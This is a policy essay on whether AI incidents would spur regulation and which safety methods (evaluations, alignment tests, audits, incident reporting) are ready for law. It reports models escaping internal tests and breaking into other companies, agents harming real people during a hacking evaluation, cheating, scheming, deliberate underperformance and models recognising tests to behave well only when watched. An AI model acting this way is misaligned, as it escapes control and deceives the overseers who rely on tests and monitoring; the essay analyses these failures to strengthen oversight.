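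One way to avoid this circularity is to describe beforehand what would count as a warning shot. Officials might agree, for example, to treat it as serious if a model copies itself to a computer outside its developer's control. *Preparing for a warning shot* recommends such predictions and commitments because they are harder to explain away during a crisis.

Thalidomide is good evidence for the skeptics, because few Americans noticed the birth defects until Kefauver's staff gave a newspaper a story with a heroine. The Cerritos collision needed much less explaining, since anyone could see why airliners might need a device that detects other planes. An AI incident will probably need more groundwork the harder it is for people to see what went wrong.

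### Whether self-interest is enough

A more optimistic group of campaigners thinks that governments can act without a warning shot. They argue that politicians could wait for most disasters to happen before acting because the victims were other people, but superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might kill the politicians too. Once politicians understand this, the campaigners expect them to take it as seriously as a hostile foreign power. The obstacle is that few politicians are paying attention, though job losses or a well-publicized statement by experts could change that.

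The main precedent for recognizing a danger without a warning shot is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, both the United States and the Soviet Union at least professed to want complete disarmament. But the precedent also supports the opposing argument, that restraint can take a scare. The governments that took the bomb seriously before 1945 responded by trying to build it, and their disarmament talks came after Hiroshima and failed. The Moscow–Washington hotline and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests both date from 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the two countries close to war.

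Critics also reply that most people do not form their beliefs about danger by this sort of reasoning. They argue that vivid experience changes people's minds, while predictions and even history mostly don't. Some suggest that the experience need not be real, and that even a detailed scenario or a film might be enough.

This is probably true of many voters, but governments do sometimes act on forecasts. They agreed to treaties on Antarctica and outer space before any disaster there, and the EU and California had already passed laws on reporting AI incidents when the break-ins happened. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to go much further and ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). Reporting rules are much less burdensome than a ban, so they are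 weak evidence that governments would pass one based on a forecast.

### No clear warning, or too many small ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a clear warning will come in time. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website for their superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive. Any AI disaster that people survive would therefore come from a weaker system, and the public may learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies could say that the real danger was misuse and that they must hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics.

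*Preparing for a warning shot* gives three reasons to expect visible failures earlier than this. Companies replace their models often, so a model with unwanted aims might act before it was strong enough to succeed, because it would not get another chance. Models are also very good at some tasks and poor at others, which could lead a model to overestimate its abilities. And progress toward very powerful AI may be slow or uneven, which leaves more time for small failures.

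The 2026 break-ins fit this second account better, because the models misbehaved in public while the damage was still small. The break-ins do not show that a far more capable system would also reveal its misbehavior, and they make another of Yudkowsky and Soares's worries more pressing, that each escape attempt will be slightly more competent and less newsworthy than the last.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight criteria for judging which incidents might succeed as warning shots, and applies them to several possible incidents. The incident must be likely, come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and a policy response must be ready.

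| Incident | In its favor | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that AI helped to cause | Sudden and terrible | AI's role would be hard to prove, and AI would help fight the disease |
| AI in military command systems | Already in use | The work is secret and gradual, and the armed forces find it useful |
| Armed robots used against crowds | Frightening pictures | People may get used to them, or blame the police |
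| An AI-assisted attack on power, water or fuel | Disrupts daily life, and AI's role may be traceable | People half expect it, and may want more AI for defense |

The essay's best evidence on what makes an impression comes from two cyberattacks that did not involve AI agents. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 an attack on the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, led to panic buying and involved the White House, although it did no physical damage. The essay concludes that disruption to daily life matters more than technical sophistication. That is plausible, but Americans may also have noticed the second attack because it happened in their country.

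The essay calls it "quite plausible" that no warning shot will lead to an appropriate response, partly because its standard for a response is high. It favors an immediate halt to more capable general AI and counts a response as effective only if it helps to prevent superintelligence, so a law requiring companies to report break-ins would hardly qualify.

A long list of criteria can also make success look less likely than it is. If an incident has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the eight criteria, independently, it has only about a 17 per cent chance of meeting them all. But after ten such incidents, the chance that at least one has met all eight is about 84 per cent, assuming that each incident is as surprising as the one before.

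Much of the dispute is about whether repeated incidents increase alarm or dull it. Repeated fuel-tank explosions helped build pressure for a rule, while tens of thousands of American road deaths a year became routine. The explosions were rare and all of one kind, and the NTSB kept pressing for a remedy. AI incidents are more varied, and no American agency has the job of investigating them.

### When shocks have led to treaties

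AI companies operate across borders, so many people in AI policy hope that a warning shot would lead to an international agreement. They often cite four earlier shocks.

| Event | International response |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Voluntary safety reviews, from 1982 |
| Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | Binding treaty in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two binding treaties within five months |
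| COVID-19, from 2019 | Binding agreement in 2025, without the United States or any direct means of enforcement |

Five conditions seem to have helped: an international body with relevant experts, a clear cause, harm that crossed borders, governments with compatible interests, and a response ready to use.

Chernobyl came close to having all five. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had admitted to an accident. This exposed a specific gap in international law, which did not require countries to warn their neighbors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the Soviet Union had already joined, had the engineers and lawyers to draft treaties on early warning and emergency help. Neither treaty set rules for building or running a reactor. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a duty to tell other countries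 about serious incidents, which is much less than most people who invoke Chernobyl have in mind.

The ozone treaty, known as the Montreal Protocol, was more ambitious. Chemists warned in 1974 that industrial gases called CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and manufacturers fought regulation for about ten years. By 1985 the UN Environment Programme had a forum for negotiations. The chemical company DuPont then supported limits because it expected to profit from substitutes, and the Reagan administration, which usually disliked regulation, backed a strong treaty. Countries have since phased out 98 per cent of the substances it covers. However, governments signed the treaty shortly before scientists confirmed that CFCs were causing the ozone hole, so a clear cause may matter less than the list suggests.

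These four cases were chosen because they are familiar, which is a poor reason, but their results differed, so they are a better guide than a list of successes. They support the modest conclusion that the size of a shock does not determine the outcome. COVID-19 killed millions of people and produced a weaker agreement than the ozone hole, which had caused no identifiable deaths. Four cases are too few to show which of the five conditions mattered. Compatible interests are also nearly part of the result, because governments that want the same thing will usually sign some agreement.

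Fukushima had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was again available, but the accident produced only a non-binding action plan. This may be because the 1986 treaties had already filled the most obvious gap.

### Chatham House's three crises

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, make a similar attempt for Chatham House, a British policy institute. They think binding international rules on AI will probably require a significant disruption, and that the disruption will help only if governments have prepared for it. They used published material and interviews to study three crises, chosen because they differed in global impact and in how governments responded.

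In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to respond. New rules followed, including the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and an international agreement on bank capital. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked computers for ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain changed how it handles cyberattacks, but little changed internationally. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines.

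Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if:

- the problem is undeniable;
- it harms all the major powers equally;
- it affects a field with respected experts;
- an institution already exists to coordinate the response.

The cases fit these conditions only loosely. COVID-19 harmed every major power, while Chernobyl, which the paper counts as a success, did far more damage to the Soviet Union than to the United States. The paper partly blames the failure over COVID-19 on the World Health Organization's lack of enforcement powers, but the IAEA could not enforce reactor safety in 1986 either.

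The paper does not present its cases as a comprehensive study, and three crises are too few to estimate how much preparation would help. Its advice to build expertise and channels of communication before a crisis is still reasonable, because both would also be useful in small incidents.

### Drugs, cars and aircraft as models

In *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, Rao (2026) reports that one of the "so-called godfathers of AI" wants governments to treat AI like other critical technologies, such as medicine or aviation. The comparison fits some dangers better than others.

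Drug and car injuries recur, so researchers can count them and find out whether a remedy works. A permanent loss of human control over AI would happen only once. This makes drug and car safety a much weaker comparison for the worst danger from AI, but not for recurring harms such as hacking or harmful medical advice.

Mid-air collisions were rare, but engineers could still test TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, in simulations because they understood how planes move. Nobody understands AI models that well. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar contrast with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line and built a better spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

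A company can suspend a model on its own servers faster than a manufacturer can recall a car, as Anthropic showed in June, but it cannot withdraw an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes exercises in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members while criminals used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. When the organizers added an equally capable open-weight competitor, the officials lost the leverage they had had over the original. Older industries offer no good parallel, since even the thalidomide tablets that remained in circulation eventually ran out, while model files can be copied indefinitely.

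Regulators of drugs and cars seem to have had decades to prepare, largely because politics delayed regulation. Once Congress had acted, the first car standards took less than five months. A law could still pass quickly despite the speed of AI development. That speed is a bigger problem for checking that a test works, because companies replace their models often, and a two-year study may end after people have stopped using the model it examined.

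An AI model may behave well only because it has detected a test, but this does little to weaken the comparison with past scandals. Volkswagen's diesel cars also detected emissions tests and polluted less during them, and regulators still found ways to test them.

### Whether it is wrong to hope for one

Campaigners who reject the hopeful view of warning shots also find it callous. They are trying to prevent disasters, and hoping for one means hoping that some people will die so that others will learn.

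The executive in Russell's story compared two futures and could say he wished for neither. He left out a third, in which governments act before a disaster. As the head of an AI company, he has more power than most people to bring that about, and he might start by saying publicly what he told Russell.

People can prepare for a disaster without wanting one, as a hospital does when it rehearses for a train crash. Chatham House is careful not to call a crisis desirable. Hoping for one also creates a practical problem, because people who think an incident would help their cause have a motive to exaggerate small ones. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that some critics already accuse researchers of overstating signs of misbehavior in models. If the public came to agree, a real warning would be easier to dismiss.

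### Rules for the wrong problem

A crisis can also prompt a strong response aimed at something other than its cause. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence. This possibility offers supporters of a ban little reassurance, since people with other aims could use the disaster just as easily.

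COVID-19 shows the opposite failure. Some scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, and biosecurity experts had worried for years about laboratory leaks. Researchers still disagree about whether a leak started the pandemic. As of August 2025, research that makes viruses more dangerous continued with few limits in most of the world, though even the possibility of a leak might have seemed reason enough to restrict it.

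A warning can also speed up the activity that worries people. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Americans concluded that they were falling behind. Within a year Congress put large sums into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Americans could easily react the same way to an AI-assisted attack by China, and companies could argue that their models are needed for defense. Anthropic has already said that the abilities that make its models useful to attackers also make them crucial for defense.

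When governments write rules in a hurry, they may leave out many of the people those rules affect. Poorer countries suffered in the 2008 financial crisis, but Chatham House notes that they had little influence on the rules that followed.

Legislators may end up acting on an incident that has nothing to do with loss of control. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a conference panel about which shocks might lead to new AI rules. Simon MacDougall of the software company ZoomInfo said that the biggest event does not always bring new regulation, and Gill Whitehead of Oxford University pointed to society's "very low tolerance for harm to children". A scandal over children and chatbots might therefore lead to a law sooner than another break-in would. Such a law could be well worth having, but it would not stop a model under test from breaking into another company.

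## Which AI safety methods could be written into rules now

Campaigners can decide what to have ready when an AI incident moves legislators, even though they cannot choose the incident. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm argues that after a crisis Congress takes the content of a new law almost entirely from existing proposals and people it already trusts.

One of gabsherm's examples is the 2008 bank rescue, which Congress supposedly based on a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. This account seems to merge two documents. Treasury officials sketched an emergency plan that spring but wrote the three-page bill in September, during the crisis. The spring plan still supports gabsherm's argument, because officials had begun to weigh their options before they needed one.

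Another example is a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Congress drew heavily on the work of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack in 2020. The essay's examples, which also include the USA Patriot Act, are all successes, and gabsherm notes that all three laws came from relationships inside government. The examples are evidence that drafts matter, but weaker evidence that outside advocates can get Congress to use theirs.

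Campaigners can draft a bill in advance or build relationships with the congressional staff who decide whose draft to read. Gabsherm concentrates on this preparation and thinks that good AI proposals already exist and lack only positioning. But a law also needs a method that works. For example, Congress could forbid companies to release a model until an approved test had shown that it would never deceive its users, though no laboratory could run that test. The agency in charge would have to waive the rule, accept a poor substitute or stop all releases, and companies could sue, as car manufacturers did over the crash-test dummy in 1972.

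Four AI safety methods that often appear in proposals differ widely in how well they meet the working test of readiness, whose criteria range from a written procedure to a bearable cost.

### Evaluations of dangerous capabilities

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software, and score how well it does. Governments already run these tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, tests frontier models before release, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that in July a network of institutes from nine countries and the EU finished its first guidance on good practice.

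Whether two evaluators would agree is less clear. Some evidence comes from reanalyses of the "time horizon", a measure of general ability developed by METR, one of the organizations that investigated the Hugging Face breach. METR records how long people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling speed changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

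Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of at least eight hours. With an error of that size, a model that scored eight hours could have a true horizon of three and a half hours or eighteen, so its developer would have good grounds to challenge the result.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem with time horizons, using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For a model, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both reanalyses used METR's own results. A second laboratory that wrote its own tasks and recruited its own people would probably get results that differed more from METR's than these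 reanalyses did.

Some newer tests are still being invented. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants, as drug trials do, to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design is promising, but one task and two models are not enough to validate it.

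Few organizations can test the most capable models before release, and AISI has no legal power to make a company share one, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The tests can also be dangerous. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its own hacking evaluations had acted against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests live and reconsidered their design. By October it could resume most of its evaluations. A law requiring such tests would have to set standards for the laboratories that run them as well as for the tests themselves.

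A government could reasonably require companies to submit their models to these evaluations and hand over the results, but it does not yet have a sound basis for setting a pass mark.

### Tests of a model's alignment

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while an alignment test is meant to show what it will do when it has a chance to misbehave. A model that breaks into a server during a test clearly has the ability to do so, but good behavior in a test is much weaker evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere.

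Suppose that a model goes through 3,000 test situations and never misbehaves. If the situations are a fair sample of real use, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on its rate of misbehavior, with 95 per cent confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of clean trials:

3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

A model that handles a million tasks a day could pass this test and still misbehave a thousand times a day. Testers also cannot be sure that the sample is fair, because they have no list of every situation the model will meet.

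METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating. METR's confidence also depended on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. METR expected that extending the approach to stronger models would take considerable work.

In September 2026 the heads of frontier AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes using this access to look for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. The developer would make specific safety claims, and the evaluators would try to verify or falsify them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators also examine how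 companies monitor and restrict the AI agents they use internally, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

These proposals are clearer about how evaluators should work than about what a well-aligned model must do. Without a common set of claims and test situations, two evaluators who both found nothing wrong might have looked for different things. A law could require companies to state their safety claims and give people access to check them. Requiring models to pass an alignment test would be premature, because nobody has specified a test that could support such a requirement.

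### External audits

An external audit can cover a company's records, staff and decisions as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months. Tests of one system, plus selected internal information | Tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between written policy and practice, undisclosed models, deliberate concealment |
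| AAL-2 | Several months. Deeper access to one or more systems, internal records and staff | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its rule for releasing the model | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years. Full access to models and records, with constant monitoring | The company did no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion, compromised hardware |
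| AAL-4 | Continuous. Checks on the hardware, several independent teams and surprise inspections | The company kept to a restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The levels are useful because an accurate audit of one model can miss other risks at the company. The company may have a riskier model that it uses only internally, or give the audited model new tools a week later. For example, an AAL-1 audit of a product on sale would not have covered the internal tests from which OpenAI's models escaped in July.

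Brundage and colleagues judged in January that auditors could already carry out AAL-1 audits and had done a few. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors standardized their methods and found ways to protect trade secrets. Their dates for AAL-3 (early 2027) and AAL-4 (late 2027) were much less certain. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI models and would benefit from such a requirement, but they openly acknowledge that the lower levels can detect little.

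In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and went well beyond ordinary outside testing. METR reports that it could publish its overall conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say which findings depended on them.

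METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Two auditors with the same documents could therefore disagree, and outsiders could not tell which was right. Brundage and colleagues want somebody to measure how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, and suggest having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access as the first.

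It is also unclear who is qualified to do the audits. Under the White House accord, companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the accord does not define who may do the work or what independence means, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to audit them. Desai runs an audit firm that sells this kind of service, so she has an interest in strict qualifications. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a supervisory body, modeled on the one that oversees American financial auditors, that could withdraw accreditation.

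Nuclear safety offers a stricter model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the government place auditors inside AI companies, much as nuclear regulators use resident inspectors. The evaluators whom companies promised to admit in September would have a similar view of the work, but that promise was voluntary.

Governments could require AAL-1 audits now, as long as they also defined what counts as an independent auditor. They could apply AAL-2 to the few leading companies while more auditors gain experience.

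### Incident reporting

Of the four methods, incident reporting is the closest to ready, and the EU and California already require some of it. A rule has to specify who must report, to whom, how soon and about what. Most of this is routine to draft, but defining an incident is hard.

A model under test might try to reach the internet and fail because a firewall blocks it. This harms nobody outside the company, but there is good reason to report it. Brundage and colleagues take from aviation the lesson that near misses are often early signs of later failures. Without a clear definition of what to report, two companies would probably treat the same attempt differently. A company with better monitoring would also notice and report more attempts, and so appear more dangerous. A rule should therefore explicitly cover near misses and internal tests, and regulators should not rank companies by the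 number of reports.

Almost any company could file a report, but somebody has to investigate it. Gabsherm lists the Cyber Safety Review Board among the American advisory bodies that have gone dormant or been dissolved, at least one of them during an investigation. Wasil and colleagues suggested regular drills and a hotline staffed by people trained to recognize AI emergencies. Both are cheap and do not depend on a reliable test of alignment.

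After its own incident, AISI told the public what its agents had done, promised specific changes and later described how it had made them, so other laboratories could copy them. A compulsory reporting system could require the same follow-up from companies.

However, incident reporting depends partly on monitoring, which is less mature. A company can report only what it notices, and in July Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

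### How a ready method can expire

AI models change every few months, and a safety method that worked on one generation may fail on the next. A good crash test, by comparison, can stay useful for decades because human anatomy stays the same.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. As models improve, evaluators need longer tasks and people to do the same tasks for comparison. If three people attempt each task, a 30-minute task requires an hour and a half of paid work, and a 30-hour task requires 90 hours.

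Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's addition of longer and more open-ended tasks. A computer can often check whether a program works, but METR's researchers had to judge the evaluations that models designed, and they found none of them useful. Human judgment of this kind is slow, and other judges might disagree.

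Developers typically monitor an AI agent by having another read its actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report from AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Earlier, in May, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing, monitoring and investigating incidents might become harder.

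This affects methods that seemed ready a year ago. METR's review of GPT-5 relied partly on the model's written reasoning, as does the monitoring that OpenAI now requires for its own tests. If a law required companies to read that reasoning, they could still comply after the reasoning stopped revealing much. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and have limits that researchers do not understand well.

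A model can also learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do this. Suppose the model with 3,000 clean trials recognized nine tests in ten and behaved well in those because it recognized them. Only the other 300 trials would be evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and the upper limit on its rate of misbehavior would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 ÷ 300, or 1 in 100. The testers might not know that the limit had risen unless they knew which tests the model had recognized.

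Capability evaluations have a similar weakness. A model that recognized a hacking test could fail on purpose, and its developer might then release it with too few safeguards. Testers can make their tests more like real work, keep the details secret and look for signs that the model recognizes the test, but a more capable model may get around each of these measures. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability is strongest when the testers can also explain why the model would have behaved the same way if it had thought nobody was watching.

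Audits go out of date because companies keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions no longer holds.

### Whether it is too early to write tests into law

A legislature that makes an immature method compulsory may be stuck with it, as European regulators were with their 1990 laboratory test for car emissions. Companies will also work to do well on a required test, even after it has stopped measuring safety. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target.

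A weak test can also create false confidence. Many people believe that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors promise much less. Customers might similarly treat an AAL-1 audit as proof that a company is safe. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits, which would replace a real safeguard with a poor one.

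AISI has taken a cautious approach. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI is not seeking to impose requirements and will work with companies on good practice that could later inform formal standards. This avoids imposing a bad rule, but companies may ignore good practice, and a crisis may come before the standards are written.

Brundage and colleagues argue that rules should have "durable goals but evolving practices". A statute would specify what an evaluation must establish, and an expert body would choose the test and replace it when it stopped working. American drug law has worked this way since 1962.

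The FDA took years to define a well-controlled study, and AI companies would replace their models many times in that period. An expert body may also exceed its powers, as the EU's General Court thought the European Commission had done over road emissions. A statute on AI tests should therefore set a deadline for the first version of the tests and state clearly what the expert body may change. It could also give each version an expiry date, so that officials have to justify an old test to keep it.

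The objection to writing safety methods into rules now is strong for an alignment pass mark, which could block safe models or approve dangerous ones. It is much weaker for incident reporting, because a badly designed reporting form mostly wastes time and officials can revise it the following year.

### Work that researchers can do beforehand

The natural first step is a written protocol that states which version of the model to test, which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets, how long each attempt lasts and how to score the result. Someone who has never met the test's designers should then try to follow it, because designers often leave out steps that seem obvious to them.

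Several laboratories could next run the protocol on the same version of a model without seeing one another's results. Legislators could use the spread between the scores to decide how large a margin any limit needs. Researchers could also include a model with a deliberately planted fault to find out how many laboratories miss it. The international network of government institutes would be a good host for these tests, since its members already compare their methods.

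Assessors will also need training, as Good Laboratory Practice inspectors did. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving extra training to graduate students and other academics, many of whom already have the technical skills. They also note that researchers may avoid testing a model because its developer could suspend their accounts or sue them. Companies could promise now not to do either to anyone who follows agreed rules.

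Cost figures are scarce. Brundage and colleagues give very uncertain estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. One AAL-2 audit for each of the six companies in the accord would therefore cost at least $6 million in total, which is little for companies that spend billions on data centers. At first, a shortage of qualified auditors is likely to limit audits more than cost does. But a small developer might find even an AAL-1 audit expensive, and legislators will need to know the price before they decide which companies a rule should cover. Evaluators could help by publishing the total staff time and computing power that each pilot uses.
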